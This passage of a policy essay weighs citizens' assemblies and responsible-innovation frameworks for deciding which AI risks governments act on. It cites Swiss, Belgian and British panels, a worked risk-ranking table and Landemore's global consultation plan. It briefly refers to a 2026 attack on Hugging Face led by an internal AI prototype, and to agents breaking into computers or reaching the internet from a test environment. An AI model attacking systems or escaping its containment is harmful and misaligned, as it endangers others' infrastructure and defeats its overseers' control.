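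In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, the development that led Amodei to call for a slowdown, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on gains in ability. They therefore want governments to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience to shocks the most neglected defence.

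They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. This gap helps explain the summer's events, since an agent can usually tell whether it has broken into a computer. It also gives some reason to doubt that the same agents could run a long campaign against humanity, which would offer few such checks.

The Hugging Face attack supports their argument about institutions. Better monitoring and tighter limits on access would probably have prevented it or stopped it sooner, and neither requires solving the alignment problem. But their argument about slow adoption is less reassuring than it seems, because the model that led the attack was an internal prototype that no customer had used. If AI does automate AI research, that will also happen first inside a few companies. Institutional reform would therefore have to cover the laboratories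 themselves, since their models can do damage before anyone outside has adopted them.

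## How would the critics have governments choose which risks to act on?

The critics mostly propose a way to decide which AI risks to act on, and rarely say which risks should come first. A ministry could use the same approach for a faulty fraud score or for a model that escapes from a test environment.

### Responsible innovation

In 2013 Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, which grew out of work for British research councils. They defined responsible innovation as taking care of the future "through collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". Each of the framework's four parts would give a ministry something to do when making decisions about AI.

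The first part is anticipation, which means asking "what if?" without claiming to predict what will happen. Before buying a system or approving a model, officials would list several ways things could go wrong and review the list as evidence arrived. A good list would include both nerve agents and wrongly stopped benefit payments.

Reflexivity means that officials examine their own assumptions and interests. A unit full of former intelligence officers will probably notice weapons risks first, and a department that also promotes the AI industry has a reason to overlook risks. Officials could put reflexivity into practice by publishing which risks they left out and who lobbied them.

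Inclusion means hearing from outsiders early enough for them to change the question. If the welfare agency consults claimants after it has signed the contract for its fraud score, they can comment on the appeal form but not on whether the agency needs a score.

The last part, responsiveness, is the ability to change course. It requires uncommitted money, a review date and the legal power to stop a system. Britain wants its proposed Manchester Compact to include the disclosure of incidents, which would help a ministry anticipate risks, but without the power to stop a system, the ministry could only learn about its failures.

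Stilgoe and his colleagues had tried these ideas on a geoengineering project called SPICE. Its researchers wanted to hold up a kilometre of hose with a balloon and pump water through it, to help find out whether spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the Earth. In 2011 a panel chaired by Macnaghten judged the plan against five criteria. The panel found the test safe and legal, but wanted the team to do more to explain its purpose, think through later uses and find out what the public thought. The research council postponed the test. The team cancelled it the following year, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that some of its members had not known about.

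An ordinary safety check would have let the balloon go up, so the procedure made a difference. But this kind of control, like the Asilomar rules, depends on public grants, which the leading AI companies don't need. The framework also has no rule for what officials should do when the people they include disagree. A ministry could carry out all four parts honestly and still not know whether to protect benefit claimants or hospitals first.

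### Consulting people about design

On AI, Stilgoe has pressed hardest for inclusion. In his 2024 essay on citizens' assemblies, he challenges Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had told NBC that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible". Stilgoe argues that if AI will be the next industrial revolution, as Schmidt believes, it is too important to leave to technology companies.

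The companies have made some attempts to consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on statements such as "the AI should not be toxic", and could add their own, such as one participant's that AI should not spread "Marxist communistic ideology". Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles and trained a version of Claude on them. On some tests, this version was less biased than one trained on the company's own principles.

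Stilgoe thinks the companies hope to find one set of human values to build into their models, and that "politics is rarely that neat". Anthropic's method supports his point, because it left out statements that divided the participants, including some on whether a model should put individual liberty or the common good first. That is a sensible way to write instructions for a chatbot, but a government has to settle such disagreements. Nobody asked the participants whether the company should train a more powerful model, or who should pay if one caused damage.

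Anthropic has not opened its later decisions in the same way. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who designs citizens' assemblies, points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team, helped by the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. She also advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that paid ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public, and she says it never came close to matching the company's reach. In 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The scale is impressive, but this sounds more like customer research than giving users a share in a decision.

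### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, picked by lottery to resemble the population, who study a question together and recommend what to do. The lottery brings in people who would never answer a government consultation. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025:

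1. **Selection.** The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who filled in a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40 of them.
2. **Evidence.** A professor explained how AI works and what it needs in data, computing power and energy. The participants also questioned two members of the national parliament and a speaker from a technology policy group.
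3. **Deliberation.** They worked in small groups with trained facilitators, sorted their concerns into eight clusters, and then argued these down to five.
4. **Recommendations.** Each group drafted proposals on one issue. The whole assembly debated them, voted where it disagreed, and watched the wording change on a large screen.

Only about one in 40 of the people invited volunteered, and volunteers are unusual. Of the 177 volunteers, 49 per cent had a university-level education, compared with 44 per cent of everyone who answered the questionnaire. The weighted lottery reduced this to 37.5 per cent in the final group, but it could not correct for traits nobody had measured, such as how much people enjoy meetings.

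Many assemblies then get a reply from the authority that set them up, which is required to give one. The Swiss assembly didn't have this step, because a university ran it with help from a foundation, and no government had asked for it.

### What the panels on AI have asked for

The People's Panel on AI, which the campaign group Connected by Data organised around the 2023 summit, was much smaller. Its 11 members, also chosen by lottery, spent several days following the public events of the AI Fringe and then made seven recommendations. They wanted a global body for AI that included citizens alongside scientists, companies and governments, and a British system of governance that put citizens at the centre of decisions. They also asked for public education, help for workers whose jobs would change, and a continuing national conversation.

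The British government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to respond to it. Researchers made more use of the panel than the government did. According to UKAIRS, a British AI research symposium, the panel later worked with Public Voices in AI, the project that also ran UCL's survey of AI researchers.

Belgium went further in 2024, while it held the presidency of the EU's Council. Its government convened 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss AI over three weekends, although their report was not binding.

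The Swiss assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit AI, and a task force on cybercrime. It also wanted more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people would keep meeting. None of the proposals mentions biased decisions or a loss of control by name, though the participants ask in their preamble for limits on how far AI systems can decide things on their own.

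Other panels have discussed AI as part of a wider subject. AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports that about 150 Europeans finished three months of work in November 2026, with technology as only one of their themes. The European Commission received their recommendations and says they will inform its work, so this panel is at least connected to an institution.

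Elsewhere, people are still asking for a citizens' assembly on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in December 2025, as one of 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee repeated the request six months later. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its vice chair was still urging the government, which includes his own party, to set one up. In Britain, a key recommendation in University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* is a permanent assembly on AI and society. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, wants to bring citizens into international talks on AI.

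There is little sign of popular demand for any of this. A British petition, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament. One badly publicised petition is weak evidence, but plenty of people worry about AI without caring much about the procedure for governing it.

No government appears to have changed its AI rules because one of these panels asked it to. Assemblies on other subjects have had more effect when politicians had agreed in advance what would follow. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law, a parliamentary committee took up their report, and two thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. But in France, President Macron promised 150 citizens that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter",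 then rejected three of the 149 straight away and weakened many others.

### Ranking five risks twice

Suppose a ministry can act on only two of five AI risks and asks a panel to choose them. Experts roughly estimate the chance of each harm in a year and the number of households it would seriously hurt. The panel multiplies the two figures to get the expected harm. It then gives each risk two scores from 1 to 5. The first is for unfairness, meaning how far the risk falls on people who didn't choose it and gain nothing from it. The second is for how hard the damage would be to undo. All the numbers here are invented.

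| Risk | Chance in a year | Households hurt | Expected harm | Unfairness | Irreversibility | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted scams | Certain | 60,000 | 60,000 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Pandemic from an engineered virus | 1% | 4,000,000 | 40,000 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Faulty welfare fraud score | Certain | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Cyberattack on hospitals | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
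| Companion chatbots that harm children | Certain | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

If the ministry ranks the risks by expected harm, it should deal with scams and the pandemic. If it ranks them by fairness and reversibility, it should deal with the fraud score and the pandemic, and scams come last. The panel rated scams low because banks can refund most victims. It rated the fraud score high because poor families can't avoid it, and a family that has lost its home can't easily get it back.

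The pandemic comes second on both lists, so the panel can recommend acting on it without deciding which list is better. The remaining disagreement is between scams and the fraud score, and experts can't resolve it with better figures. In Stirling's terms, the panel has opened up the assessment.

Both methods have obvious flaws. If another expert puts the chance of a pandemic at 0.1 per cent, its expected harm falls from 40,000 to 4,000 and it drops from second place to last. The other ranking ignores probability, so it wouldn't change, but it would also give a nearly impossible disaster the same score as a likely one. It ignores how many families are affected too, so one wrongly accused family would count as much as 20,000. The first method counts households, so it treats a family that loses its savings like a family that loses a child. A panel would have to argue about all of this, and so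 should officials, who usually make these choices without writing them down.

### Can ordinary people do this?

Schmidt objects that the subject is too hard for citizens. He is right about some tasks, and a panel of 40 citizens should not have to work out how OpenAI's agents reached the internet. But the panel in the example did not need to understand viruses to decide how much irreversibility matters. The residents' panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made a similar judgment about genetic engineering in the 1970s.

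Whoever picks the experts has a lot of power over the result. In Switzerland, EPFL's AI Center organised the assembly, and one of its own professors gave the main lectures, which included material on Swiss AI projects. One proposal then asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example recipient. Participants rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, though universities were already by far the most trusted organisations in the survey before the assembly. Participants also ended up with a more favourable view of AI than they had started with, which may simply be because they learned something. Still, critics would have been scathing if an AI company had run the same event and participants had proposed more money for it. A fairer arrangement would let opposing groups each name some of the witnesses and let the citizens call others.

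Officials can't show a citizens' panel some of the secret evidence, such as exactly how a model helps someone build a weapon, so the panel has to trust the people summarising it. The panel could still decide how large a risk is worth taking for which benefits, or who should bear the burden of a delay. Much of the secret information about AI is only commercially sensitive, and a government could make companies disclose it to a panel.

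An assembly is too slow to help in an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about four days, which is less time than it takes to send out an assembly's invitations.

An assembly should therefore not investigate what went wrong in an incident or choose the immediate response. It is better placed to set limits beforehand. For example, it might recommend that officials be able to suspend a model for 30 days if they publish their reasons, and that they need a court's permission to extend the suspension. Another assembly could later review whether officials had kept to those limits. When the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks in June, there were no such limits to check its action against.

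The final decision should probably also stay with people voters can remove. The British petition would have had the government enact everything an assembly recommended, but the 40 people on a panel are not accountable to anyone, and they may misjudge what the public wants. In March 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes that had begun with a citizens' assembly on gender equality, though the government had changed the assembly's wording.

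### Would the public choose differently?

The EPFL AI Center survey gives mixed support to critics of frontier AI policy who write as if a public with a real say would put present harms first. Malicious uses such as hacking worried 81 per cent of respondents, and 63 per cent worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. Biased or unfair decisions came last of the six problems listed, at 50 per cent. Respondents' concerns therefore overlapped considerably with the Bletchley agenda. However, only about one in ten of those invited answered, and people who felt unfamiliar with AI may have chosen not to.

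After four days of discussion, the assembly had turned to jobs, schools, copyright and human companionship, which neither the Bletchley organisers nor their best-known opponents had made top priorities. People who favour assemblies because they expect their own priorities to win may not get that result.

A lottery also leaves out people who have organised. The trade unions that protested about the Bletchley summit will still have members and lawyers next year, and will remember what ministers promised them, whereas the 40 Swiss citizens went home after their second weekend. Some disputes need that persistence. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how Americans spent about ten years arguing over an algorithm that decides who gets a donated kidney. An early proposal would have produced the most extra years of life, much like ranking by expected harm, but it favoured younger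 patients. After patients, doctors and officials had argued over it, the final version reserved only the best fifth of kidneys for those likely to live longest with them. It also began counting a patient's wait from the start of dialysis, which helped people whose doctors had been slow to put them on the list. Most of those involved could accept the result, which a few weekends of discussion would not have been enough to reach.

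### A plan for the whole world

The most ambitious proposal is the one that Landemore published in August 2026. She was responding to a statement on AI by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, who called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. The public appeared in it only as a beneficiary. Landemore wants a consultation in three tiers, each slower and deeper than the one before:

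1. Within months, chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them and what it should never do. AI models draft a short "constitution" from the answers, and show where regions disagree.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the text.

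If AI advances as fast as some people fear, the world will at least have the first draft. Landemore chose the chatbots because OpenAI, Google and Meta each reach about a billion people a month, which no government can do.

She acknowledges that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and that the companies would control the tools. She also cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values expressed in leading models' output are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries it compared them with. AI summaries could also obscure specific concerns. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 are about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might group these under a heading such as "community impact", and the 200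 people could not easily find out that this had happened.

Landemore responds to the concern about representation by noting that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. But women in some of those countries waited more than a century for the vote, and a plan whose main advantage is speed can't rely on a correction that slow. Her second and third tiers are a better answer, but they are also the expensive ones, and the first tier would give companies a document to cite if the others never happened.

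By late September, she wanted a more independent process. Eleven days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed that a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity should set the pace, free of both the AI companies and national governments. This removes the conflict of interest in asking a company's chatbot how the company should behave, but it also excludes everyone with the power to enforce the answer. She expects her global constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. That might be enough for broad principles, but a company that breaks a limit on the pace of development for six months may gain a lead that later embarrassment won't undo. To enforce such a limit, some government would have to turn the assembly's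 answer into law.
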